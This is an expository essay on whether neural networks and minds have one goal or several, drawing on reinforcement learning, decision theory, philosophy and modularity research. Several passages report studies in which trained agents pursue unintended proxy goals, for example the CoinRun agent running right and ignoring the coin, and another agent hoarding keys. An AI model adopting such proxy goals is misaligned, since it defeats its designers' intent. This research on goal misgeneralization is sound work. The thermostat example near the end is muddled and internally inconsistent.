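# Inferring from a network's architecture whether it has one goal or many

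## Background: networks, modules, drives and goals

People often infer what a mind wants from how it is built. They may argue that a mind with separate parts wants separate things, so a person whose brain has one region for hunger and another for planning must have rival interests. They may also argue that a connected whole wants one thing, so an artificial neural network, whose connections all learned together, must have a single aim. Both arguments infer motives, which show mostly in behaviour, from structure, which an observer can study by tracing connections.

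Whether a network has one goal or many affects how consistently it will act, because a network with several goals and no settled way of ranking them may do something one day and undo it the next. It also matters for repair and control, because changing one part may change what the whole network pursues, or may only remove a skill.

### Networks and modules

A neural network is a set of simple units with connections between them. In a brain, the units are neurons and the connections are synapses. In an artificial network, each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and sends the answer on. The units usually sit in layers, with the input at one end and the output at the other.

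A network learns through changes to its weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains this with photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The builder first chooses an architecture, meaning how the units are connected and grouped. This leaves many parameters, including the weights, to be set. A cost function measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of example pictures, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce this cost. The builder then tests the network on pictures not used in training, because it could score perfectly on the training pictures just by memorising them.

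A network's weights can change while its architecture stays fixed, so two networks with the same architecture can do quite different things. A wiring diagram therefore leaves out a good deal, much as it does in biology. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a complete map of the neurons and connections of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

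In the loosest sense, a module is any part of a system that can be identified by its job, such as the visual area of a brain. He and colleagues call a system modular when its functional specialisation is very pronounced, meaning that particular functions consistently recruit only particular parts. They add that these functional parts usually correspond to physically distinct ones. They do not always correspond, because what a part does is a different fact from how it connects to the rest, and researchers measure the two in different ways. An integrated network is the opposite extreme, and its units do not divide into weakly connected groups. Engineers also call a network monolithic when it does the whole task by itself.

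### Reward and Q-values

Many of the experiments that bear on motives use reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by acting and receiving a number, the reward, after each action. *Reward Machines* (2020) sets out the standard definitions. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and takes an action *a*. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of present and future rewards with later ones discounted:

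return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

Suppose a robot stands at a junction. If it turns right, it reaches a small charger on the first step and receives a reward of 4. If it turns left, it receives nothing on the first step and a reward of 10 from a larger charger on the second. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, turning left has a Q-value of 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and turning right has a Q-value of 4, so the robot should go left. With γ at 0.3, turning left has a Q-value of 3, so the robot should go right. The robot's parts and connections are the same in both cases.

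When there are too many states to list, a neural network can estimate the Q-values. A deep Q-network takes a description of the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value, but sometimes picks one at random so that it tries actions it would otherwise never take.

### Drives, goals and training objectives

A drive is a standing tendency to bring about or maintain one kind of outcome, such as a level of food or water. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, connect drives to reward. In their account a need is a gap between the body's present state and its best state, and the reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive that comes from such gaps. They put all the needs into one "drive function". Its simplest version is the ordinary distance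 between where the body is and where it should be:

d = √[(food gap)² + (water gap)²]

An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water has a combined drive of 5. Drinking enough to close the water gap lowers the drive to 3, for a reward of 2. Eating enough to close the food gap lowers it only to 4, for a reward of 1. But if the animal drinks first, the same meal lowers the drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. Thirst makes food less rewarding, and Yoshida and colleagues note that researchers have observed such competition between needs in real behaviour. The animal has two drives in the ordinary sense, hunger and thirst, and a single formula that determines how much each one counts, so counting its drives would not reveal whether it has a common rule for trading them off.

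A goal is an outcome toward which a system organises its behaviour across varied circumstances. The variation matters most in this definition because it helps distinguish between possible goals. If a cat walks to the same corner every evening and finds its bowl there, its goal could be the food or the corner. If someone then moves the bowl, we can tell much more about which it was from where the cat walks next.

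The training objective is the quantity that learning adjusts a network to improve, such as a loss to be lowered or a reward to be raised. The builder of an artificial network writes this objective down. Nobody wrote one down for the brain, so, as He and colleagues observe, neuroscientists have to infer something like an objective for each region.

An agent's goal may differ from its training objective, although the well-known reward hypothesis seems to encourage treating them as the same. The hypothesis, which Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote in *Reward*, a university lecture, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. This is a claim about how to describe goals, so even if every goal matches some possible reward, an agent that learned from one reward may still pursue an outcome that matches a different one.

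Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun, in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Its behaviour fitted the goal of moving right, although its training objective was to get the coin. Both goals would have produced the same score in training, so training did not favour the coin, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

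The agent's behavior could be explained by a goal of moving right or a goal of reaching the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues tested the two explanations by making the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The agent had two components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how good each situation is. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's job is to guide the actor's learning, and in these trials the actor alone chose the moves, so this difference isn't enough to establish an inner conflict.

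The same gap can appear outside reinforcement learning. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines the problem for any learning method as one where, in new situations, the system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. In one of its examples, an agent meant to visit a set of rewarding points learns to imitate whoever is demonstrating the route. Evolution is a more familiar example, which Langosco and colleagues also mention. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, yet people mostly care about things like food and love, and few try to have as many descendants as possible.

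The order of training also affects what a network ends up pursuing. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve of the agents learned one target. The other 96 began as copies of those twelve and then learned a second target. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs in all, and recorded which object it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping their order could change the final preferences considerably. Copies of the same network therefore developed different preferences even though their architecture was identical.

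The preferences were also fairly orderly. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In 89.73% of held-out test pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this ordering, since each stage rewarded only one target. These results come from toy mazes.

Even the direction of such preferences is hard to predict. In these mazes, shape tended to matter more than colour. But in a similar maze test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

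### From separate wiring to separate motives

With these terms in hand, it is possible to spell out what "it has separate parts, so it wants separate things" has to assume. If the conclusion is that the system is divided in its motives, the argument needs four links:

1. **Separate wiring.** The units fall into groups, with many connections inside each group and few between groups.
2. **Separate functions.** Different tasks depend on different groups.
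3. **Separate things sought.** The groups work toward different outcomes, and do not merely contribute different skills to the same one.
4. **No common rule.** Nothing settles, in a stable way, how much of one outcome to give up for another.

Each link is a claim of its own. It needs its own evidence, and it can fail while everything before it holds.

The claim about wiring often rests on evidence about activity. A brain scan may show that one area is more active when people look at faces than when they look at objects. As He and colleagues stress, this is a correlation and does not show that the area is necessary for the task. It also does not show how densely the area connects to its neighbours, which requires a separate study.

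Even if a network's wiring falls into groups, two groups may do the same job, as two kidneys do, and one group may do several. He et al. report that some brain regions appear to be inherently multi-functional, and warn that a component's role may change between tasks or contexts.

Separate functions need not mean separate aims, though this is probably the easiest inference to make without noticing. Evidence from people with brain damage, summarised by He and colleagues, shows that language is separable from navigation, reasoning and mathematics. Someone who has lost much of their language may still find their way home. It would be odd to conclude that their language and navigation areas had served different aims, since asking for directions and finding the way are both useful for the same trip.

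Finally, parts that seek different things may still follow a common rule. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built an agent of this kind. It moved around a grid and had to keep four internal supplies near their set levels while all of them slowly ran down. Each supply had its own Q-network, rewarded only for that supply, so the wiring and the objectives were both separate by design. But the agent had only one body, so it needed an arbiter, a part or process that turns several recommendations into one action. The arbiter added the networks' values for each action, and the agent took the action with the highest total. This is a fixed rule for trading one supply against another, even though no single network contains it. For example, if the food network gives 5 for going left and 1 for going right, and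 the water network gives 0 and 3, the totals are 5 and 4, and the agent goes left.

Dulberg and colleagues also trained one undivided network of about the same size, with a single reward that combined all four supplies. Halfway through the run they froze one supply at 20, far above its set level of 5 and outside anything the networks had encountered. The agent with four networks kept its other three supplies steady, while the undivided agent's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover. Both agents had the same job of keeping all four supplies in balance, but the division affected how one fault spread, at least in this small world.

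The second everyday inference, from one connected network to one goal, does not follow from reversing this list. A network without separate wiring lacks one route to divided motives, but several drives could still share the same units. In another game in the study by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained on a single reward learned to pursue something that was never rewarded. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were now useless. The researchers described what it had learned as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

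## What it means to have one goal or several

The agent that gathered every key and sometimes visited a chest seems to have had two goals. Someone could also describe it as having one goal, a high score in which keys count for a lot and chests for a little. Both descriptions might fit everything it did. It is hard to choose between them because "several goals" can mean plurality, conflict or disunity.

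Plurality means a system seeks more than one thing. Conflict means those things are best served by different acts. Disunity means the system has no stable rule for trading them off.

Suppose Maria wants exercise and fresh air. On a fine day a long walk gives her both, so she has plurality without conflict. On a stormy day she can get exercise at the gym or fresh air on her covered balcony, so her two goals conflict. If she always picks the gym after three days without exercise and the balcony otherwise, she has conflict without disunity. She would be disunited if she set off for the gym, turned back for the balcony and then set off again, with nothing new to explain the changes.

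A stable rule can give different answers on different days. Maria's depends on how long she has gone without exercise, and an animal's may depend on how hungry it is. But if a rule can depend on anything, we can find one that fits any record of choices. "Gym on the 3rd, balcony on the 4th, gym on the 9th" fits a month of Maria's choices perfectly but doesn't explain them. So a proposed rule should predict choices that nobody used to work it out, as Brown and Young's scores did for their maze agents.

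### Adding drives together

The simplest stable rule gives each drive a fixed weight. If U₁, U₂ and so on are the scores that an option gets on each drive, its overall value is

V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Every option then has a single number, and a system that picks the option with the highest number behaves exactly as if it had one utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred options. Dulberg and colleagues' agent with four Q-networks works this way, with all its weights equal to 1. An observer who saw only its choices could not distinguish it from an agent with one network that had learned the totals.

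It is less obvious when a system has to work this way. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), by the economist John Harsanyi, gave the standard answer. Harsanyi asked how to judge what is good for a society from what is good for its members, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who or what is doing the ranking. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) applies it to the competing interests of one individual.

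The theorem is about prospects, which are chances of various outcomes, such as a 50% chance of food. It assumes that each drive ranks prospects in line with four axioms, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state roughly as follows:

- **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
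- **Independence.** If X is better than Y, mixing the same chance of Z into both leaves the first mixture better.
- **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The system's overall ranking must obey the same axioms. It must also satisfy Pareto indifference, which means that if two prospects are equally good for every drive, they are equally good overall. Harsanyi's theorem is that, under these conditions, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the drives' utilities, with the same weights in every situation, plus a constant that doesn't affect choices.

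A coin toss shows where the adding comes from. In one gamble, an animal gets both food and water on heads and nothing on tails. In another, it gets only food on heads and only water on tails. Either way hunger has a 50% chance of relief, and so does thirst, so each drive ranks the gambles equally and the animal must too. By the axioms, the value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' values, so

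½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(food) + ½V(water)

If we set the value of getting neither food nor water at 0, the value of getting both is the value of food plus the value of water. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's full proof uses the same comparison, with fruit for two people.

A system can be unified without being a weighted sum of its drives if it breaks Pareto indifference, which the theorem assumes. Suppose an animal with the drive function of Yoshida and colleagues is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water, and always picks the gamble with the lower average drive. One gamble gives it both or neither with equal probability, leaving its drive at 0 or 5, an average of 2.5. The other gives it only food or only water with equal probability, leaving its drive at 4 or 3, an average of 3.5. The animal prefers the first gamble, even though its chance of food and its chance of water are the same in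 both. This breaks Pareto indifference, and the animal's drives don't simply add up, yet it follows the same formula for every choice.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, as Pitis points out. This could fail in a system whose parts each learn their own predictions, because the part concerned with food might predict rain while the part concerned with water predicts sun. Harsanyi noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate. Without it, the system could work against one of its own drives.

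Scholars have long disputed how much the theorem shows even when its assumptions hold. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, trace the dispute to the economist Amartya Sen, who regarded Harsanyi's result as mainly a way of representing preferences. The utilities in it come from choices between gambles and may not measure how well off anyone is. John Weymark added that the adding is partly a matter of convention. If we cube every overall value, the options stay in the same order but the values are no longer sums. Applied to drives, the objection is that a weighted sum may describe an animal's choices perfectly even if nothing in its brain has the strengths used in that sum or adds them.

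Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by adding the premise that someone already ranks certain outcomes by summing an independent measure of each person's welfare. They also suppose that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They then prove that any other ranking that meets the conditions must be a weighted sum of those same measures. Applying this to an animal would require evidence beyond its choices, both to measure its hunger and to give a reason to think that adding such measures is the right benchmark.

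### Fixed weights that come apart over time

Even an agent that always adds its drives with fixed weights can undo its own plans. Pitis's example is a procrastinator who can either work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and work is worth 0.3, but play loses half its value for each day of delay while work loses only a tenth. In terms of the discount factor γ, play has 0.5 and work has 0.9. The agent adds the two streams of value, which gives:

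| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the agent faces the same payoffs, so it plays again, and it keeps doing this until it has carried out the worst of the four plans. It has two objectives and a fixed way of adding them, and each day's choice is the one it ranks highest that day. It still ends up with the worst plan because its preferences about Tuesday change between Monday and Tuesday.

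Pitis proves that this problem is general. If objectives can have different discount factors, no rule for combining them can always meet Harsanyi's conditions and also keep today's preferences about tomorrow consistent with the preferences held tomorrow, provided the rule gives every objective some weight and depends only on the present situation. The problem does not arise when the discount factors are equal. Pitis solves it by letting the rule depend on the past, which requires one extra parameter per objective. In the example, the agent could remember how many days had passed, halving the weight on play each day and cutting the weight on work by a tenth. On the second day, working from then on would be worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while one more day of play would bring the total to only 2.68, so the agent would start work as planned.

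This matters for the definition of disunity. The procrastinator's rule is stable in that it never changes, but it doesn't settle how much play to give up for work on a given day, because the answer depends on when the agent is asked. A single memory would settle it without any change to the agent's two objectives.

### The same three drives under three rules

Suppose a system has three drives and can have one of three options, A, B or C. From best to worst, the first drive ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. These rankings stay the same, and only the rule that combines them changes.

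To use fixed weights, the system needs numerical strengths as well as rankings:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 (ABC) | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Drive 2 (BCA) | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Drive 3 (CAB) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 9 |

With equal weights, the overall order is ABC. If the weight on the second drive doubles, the totals become 13, 16 and 14, and the order becomes BCA. Both orders are consistent, and either would look like a single goal from outside. There is no disunity, even though the drives conflict over every pair of options.

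Now suppose the system ignores the strengths of its drives and chooses whatever most of them favour. Drives 1 and 3 rank A above B, drives 1 and 2 rank B above C, and drives 2 and 3 rank C above A, so the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Political theorists have long known this cycle as a problem for elections, and Mahendra Prasad uses the same three rankings for three voters in *A re-interpretation of the normative foundations of majority*.

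A system that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can lose money without limit. If it holds A and will pay a penny for an improvement, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It then holds A again, has lost three pennies, and will make the same trades again. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The system's final choice also depends on the order in which it compares the options. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, it ends up with C, but if it starts with B and C, it ends up with A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

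People may also have preferences of this kind. *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (May, 1954) argues from experiments and theory that in many economic situations no utility function fits an individual's preferences even approximately. If so, a person with an ordinary brain can fail the test for a single utility function.

The last rule gives each drive a veto, so the system swaps one option for another only if the swap lowers no drive's score. Going from A to B lowers the scores of drives 1 and 3, and going from B to A lowers the score of drive 2. Swapping either way within the other pairs also lowers at least one drive's score, so the system never swaps and keeps whichever option it started with. This makes it safe from the money pump, but it has no ranking of A, B and C.

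### Vetoes, contracts and the case for merging

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) turned the veto case into a general theory. His example is a committee of two choosing a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and both must agree to any change, so they keep whichever topping they start with.

Wentworth stresses that the committee lacks a preference between A and B, which is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent will swap either one for the other if it loses nothing by doing so, but the committee refuses both swaps. Now let A+ be a version of A that scores slightly higher on every drive. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would give up B for A+. The three-drive committee would not, because B still beats A+ on the second drive, which would veto the swap.

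Wentworth then shows that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, so long as they contain no cycles. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee makes only changes that lower no member's utility. He takes this as some support for the view that humans contain many "subagents" with competing wants. He guesses that a full scan of a human brain would look more like several optimisers negotiating than like a single optimiser.

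The theorem is weaker evidence for that guess than it may seem, because the smallest committee that reproduces a system's choices can differ from the parts that produce them. The three-drive system leaves A, B and C unranked, but so would a committee of two members with the rankings ABC and CBA. An observer who inferred the subagents from the system's refusals could therefore find two, even though the system has three drives. A single network could also learn to refuse all these swaps without having any subagents.

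Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, argues that the committee's members have a reason to merge. In the new pizza example, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade, and if they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni.

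The proposed solution is a contract in which John gives up his veto on switching from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his on switching from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking of the three toppings and behaves like one agent. This contract could be unfair, because if one kind of offer came up far more often than the other, one person would concede far more often. So each gives up the veto only with some probability, and they choose the probabilities to keep anchovy exactly as common as before. They then have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer.

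The argument for a strict gain needs two options that every member ranks the same way, and a third that the committee can't rank against either of them. In the pizza case, the first two are mushroom and pepperoni, and the third is anchovy. Drives with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB disagree about every comparison, so there is no such pair, and a contract between them could only help one drive at another's expense. *Why Not Subagents?* would already count this system as a utility maximiser, one that gives A, B and C the same utility and doesn't swap between equals. Once A+ is available, that description no longer fits, for the reason given above. The argument for a contract then applies, because all three drives rank A+ above A and the committee can't rank B against either.

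Even then, the system may not have to complete its preferences. Suppose it holds A and foresees being offered B for A and then A+ for B. It could see that A+ beats A on every drive and make both swaps without ever deciding how B ranks against A. It needs the contract only if it looks no further than the next swap. *Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges this oddity in its own set-up, where the members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. It suggests that the planning might come from outside, for example from evolution or a designer. It also assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely and that their bargaining doesn't break down.

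Part of the disagreement is about what to expect of real systems. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker holds that many systems will avoid sure losses, such as the money pump, but far fewer will take every sure gain. The other expects sufficiently competent participants to do both. A veto system already avoids sure losses, so it faces pressure to merge only if it is also expected to take every sure gain. The strength of that pressure on a given animal or network depends on what selected it and what it can foresee.

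### What makes it true that a system has a goal

The discussion so far has taken the drives as given. With a real brain or network, someone has to decide what its goals are, and philosophers disagree about what would make the answer correct.

One view is that a system's goals depend on its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. That behaviour includes what the system would do in circumstances that never arise. Defining goals by behaviour across varied circumstances comes close to his view.

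On this view, internal structure is only indirect evidence of a system's goals, because two systems with the same dispositions have the same goals, however different their wiring. Structure can still help us guess what a system would do in situations nobody has tried. Someone who understood the CoinRun agent's network well enough might have predicted that it would run past a coin that had been moved from its usual place.

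The usual objection to Dennett is that some ways of producing behaviour seem too stupid to involve a mind. Ned Block made the point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person just by looking up its replies. Likewise, a machine with a stored move for every situation could act just as a planner does, and on Dennett's view it would have the planner's goals.

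A second view is that a goal must be something inside the system. Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that to want something is to have an inner representation of it that plays the right part in causing one's behavior. On this view, Block's machine has no goals, no matter what it does, because it has no such representation of what its moves are for.

Structure matters much more here, but only a specific kind. An investigator would have to find a state that stands for an outcome and show that changing this state changes what the system pursues. The investigator can't learn this from the groups in a wiring diagram, because a group of units might hold representations of several outcomes, or only part of a representation that is spread across many groups.

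Dennett described a case that is awkward for this view. He once heard a programmer complain that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful for beating the program, yet nothing in the program represented such a policy. The early queen moves resulted from its many rules interacting during play. If we insist on an inner representation, we must either deny that the program had this tendency in any sense that counts or stretch the word "representation" to cover it.

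Other philosophers focus on how an agent deals with its own motives. Christine Korsgaard, in a 1989 article on personal identity, argued that a person is one agent because she has one body and has to decide what to do with it. When she deliberates, she sees herself as something over and above her desires that chooses among them. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard compared this to a city with a constitution. An act belongs to the city if it results from the proper procedure, but not if one faction takes over. Carol Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), argued that there is one agent wherever there is a commitment to weigh everything together and act on the overall result. She therefore accepted that a group of people could be one agent and that one human being could contain several.

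These accounts are mainly about who is acting, and secondarily about what the agent seeks. They also give structure the smallest role. Structure could show whether self-government is possible, since parts that exchange no information can hardly weigh anything together. But someone who governs herself well could have the same structure as someone who has given up trying.

### A pair of thermostats, a committee and a divided person

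Suppose two thermostats control one room. One switches on a heater whenever the temperature is below 22°C, and the other switches on a cooler whenever it is above 18°C. Between 18°C and 22°C both machines run, but the heater is stronger, so the room slowly warms to 22°C and stays there.

Suppose a heater and an air conditioner, each with its own dial, together keep a room at 22°C, and the air conditioner runs constantly. Someone who saw only a thermometer would say that the system had one goal, keeping the room at 22°C. Someone who also saw the electricity bill would doubt this, because no sensible way of keeping a room at that temperature involves cooling it constantly. Dennett treated a thermostat as a very simple case of a system with beliefs and desires, and on his view the two-goal description is better here because it predicts the bill as well as the temperature. On the representational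 view, the system also has two goals if a dial counts as a representation, because there are two dials with two settings, and turning either one changes what its machine does. For Korsgaard and Rovane, there is no agent in the room, so there is nothing to be unified or divided.

The two thermostats in this room have conflicting goals, but the outcome is stable. One machine is more powerful than the other, and that difference settles the conflict. An engineer who studied only the thermostats' wiring would miss it.

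Suppose the three members of a committee rank their options ABC, BCA and CAB. The committee is physically very modular, since its parts are separate people. But if the members decide by adding up scores, we can predict the committee's decisions from one consistent order, and on Dennett's view it has a goal of its own. If they vote on pairs of options, the majority preferences form a cycle, and we do better to predict from the members and the agenda. On the representational view, we would look for something like a policy in the minutes that the staff read and carry out. A policy of ABC would count as the committee's goal even though two of the three members rank the options differently. On Rovane's view, the committee is a single agent if its members are committed to reaching joint conclusions and acting on them. They might have that commitment under either voting rule, although a cycle would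 make it hard for them to succeed.

The divided person could be Pitis's procrastinator, who plays every day and always means to start work tomorrow. Her playing alone suggests that she cares only about play. If she also blocks games on her computer, asks a friend to check on her and is upset each evening, treating her as someone with two wishes predicts all this much better. On the representational view, she has two wishes if two inner states each push her toward a different act, whether those states occupy separate regions of her brain or are different patterns in the same neurons.

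For Korsgaard, being torn between work and play is a sign that the woman is one agent. Both wishes are hers to deal with, and she has to decide between them because she can't work and play at once. She governs herself badly, but she is still one agent, just as a city with a weak government is still one city. Rovane's view would give a different answer only if the woman gave up on reconciling the two wishes and pursued one set of projects in the mornings and another in the evenings, without trying to weigh them together. There could then be two agents in one body, though a brain scan might look much the same before and after she gave up.

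## Structural, functional and representational modularity

A brain scan might show that a brain is modular, but it may not settle how many agents the body contains. "Modular" has at least three meanings. Structural modularity means that units form groups with many connections inside them and few between them. Functional modularity means that different parts perform different functions, so damage to one part can impair one task and spare another. Representational modularity means that different kinds of information lie along separate directions in the network's activity, even where the same units carry all of them. It is easy to find one kind of modularity and claim another, and experiments on artificial networks show how this inference can fail.

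### Measuring connections

Researchers usually measure structural modularity with a score called Q. They divide the units into groups and find the share of all connections that run inside a group. They then subtract the share they would expect if someone rewired the network at random, leaving each unit with as many connections as before. In symbols,

Q = (1/M) Σ (Aᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)

where the sum covers every pair of units in the same group. M is the total number of connections, Aᵢⱼ is 1 if a connection runs from unit i to unit j and 0 if not, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of that connection after random rewiring.

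Suppose a network has two groups of 100 units. All 20,000 possible connections inside the groups exist, but only a tenth of the possible connections between them do, or 2,000. The share of connections that fall inside groups is 20,000 out of 22,000, or 0.91. Random rewiring would put half of the connections inside groups, so the modularity Q is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41.

Q would be 0 if every possible connection between the groups existed, and 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups, if none did. For g equal groups the maximum is 1 − 1/g, so ten groups could reach 0.9. A Q of 0.45 therefore means almost complete separation in a network with two groups, but a good deal of mixing in a network with ten.

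### Measuring what a part does

Q doesn't reveal what any group is for. To learn that, researchers have to watch the units at work or damage them.

Watching gives a measure of selectivity, which is how far a unit responds to one task rather than another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, compare how much a unit's activity varies across the trials of two tasks:

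selectivity = (variance in A − variance in B) ÷ (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit with a variance of 9 in task A and 1 in task B scores 0.8. A score of 1 or −1 means that the unit varies in only one of the tasks, and 0 means that it varies equally in both. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised if it scores above 0.5 or below −0.5.

Selectivity, like activity in a brain scan, is only a correlation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) borrows two neuroscientists' comparison to a speedometer, which follows a car's speed closely but does nothing to move the car.

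Ablation comes closer to showing what a part causes. The researcher removes the part, usually by setting its activity to zero, and tests what fails. Neuroscientists who study people mostly rely on strokes and injuries, which rarely damage exactly the area of interest. In an artificial network, researchers can remove any part, restore it and remove another.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

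If structural modularity guaranteed functional modularity, we could learn what depends on what from a wiring diagram. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether it does, using a network with two groups of 100 neurons and every possible connection inside each group. They varied the number of connections between the groups from one to all 10,000 in each direction.

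Each group saw a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. Each group can recognise its own digit alone and needs to know only whether the other group's digit is odd or even. The task thus splits into two recognition jobs and a one-bit message, which should make it easy for the groups to specialise.

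Béna and Goodman looked for specialisation in three ways. First, they passed a group's output through a layer of five neurons and retrained only the last connections to name one digit or the other. A specialised group should do well on its own digit and badly on its partner's. Second, they searched for the 5% of the network's weights most useful for recognising a given digit and counted how many lay in each group. Third, they kept one digit the same while changing the other and checked how similar a group's activity remained.

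At a Q of 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between the groups remain, there was little or no specialisation on any measure. On the retraining and similarity measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, when less than 1% of those connections remained. On the weight measure it rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. Since the maximum Q is 0.5, the groups had to be nearly disconnected from each other before their separate wiring ensured separate functions.

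In the 2025 study, Béna and Goodman repeated the test with groups of 25 neurons and added ablation. They trained a reader to identify both digits from the activity of the two groups, silenced one group, and measured which digit the reader then got wrong. They also trained separate readers on each group alone. If a reader that sees only the left group names the left digit correctly 91% of the time and the right digit 28% of the time, correcting for the 10% success rate of guessing gives scores of (91 − 10)/90 = 0.9 and (28 − 10)/90 = 0.2. The group's specialisation is the difference, 0.7. Even when Q exceeded 0.4, the networks specialised only weakly on all three of the study's measures.

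A likely reason is that even a few connections let a group pass on much more about its digit than its partner needs. With 25 neurons in each group, a tenth of the possible connections is still about 62 in each direction, and the task requires only one bit. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the small message may explain why specialisation appeared only at such extremes, and that a task requiring more communication might give a different curve.

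Specialisation also depended on conditions other than wiring. When the two digits often matched, the groups specialised less, because each digit helped to predict the other. When both groups received both digits, they specialised mainly if neither had enough neurons to recognise both digits by itself. The groups generally specialised more when neurons or connections were scarce, and the need to limit wiring is also one proposed reason why brains become modular.

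In some versions, each group proposed an answer and the network used the more confident group's answer. Often one group ended up making all the decisions and could recognise both digits, while the other supplied it with information. This counts as low specialisation because the measures detect only whether a group recognises one digit and not the other, even though deciding and informing are different functions. So a measure of functional modularity depends on which functions the researcher thought to list.

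Specialisation also changed within a single trial. In well-connected networks, it fell as soon as the groups began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, the group that had not yet received its own digit began to process the other group's. The wiring stayed the same throughout, so a wiring diagram could not have shown what each group was doing at a given moment.

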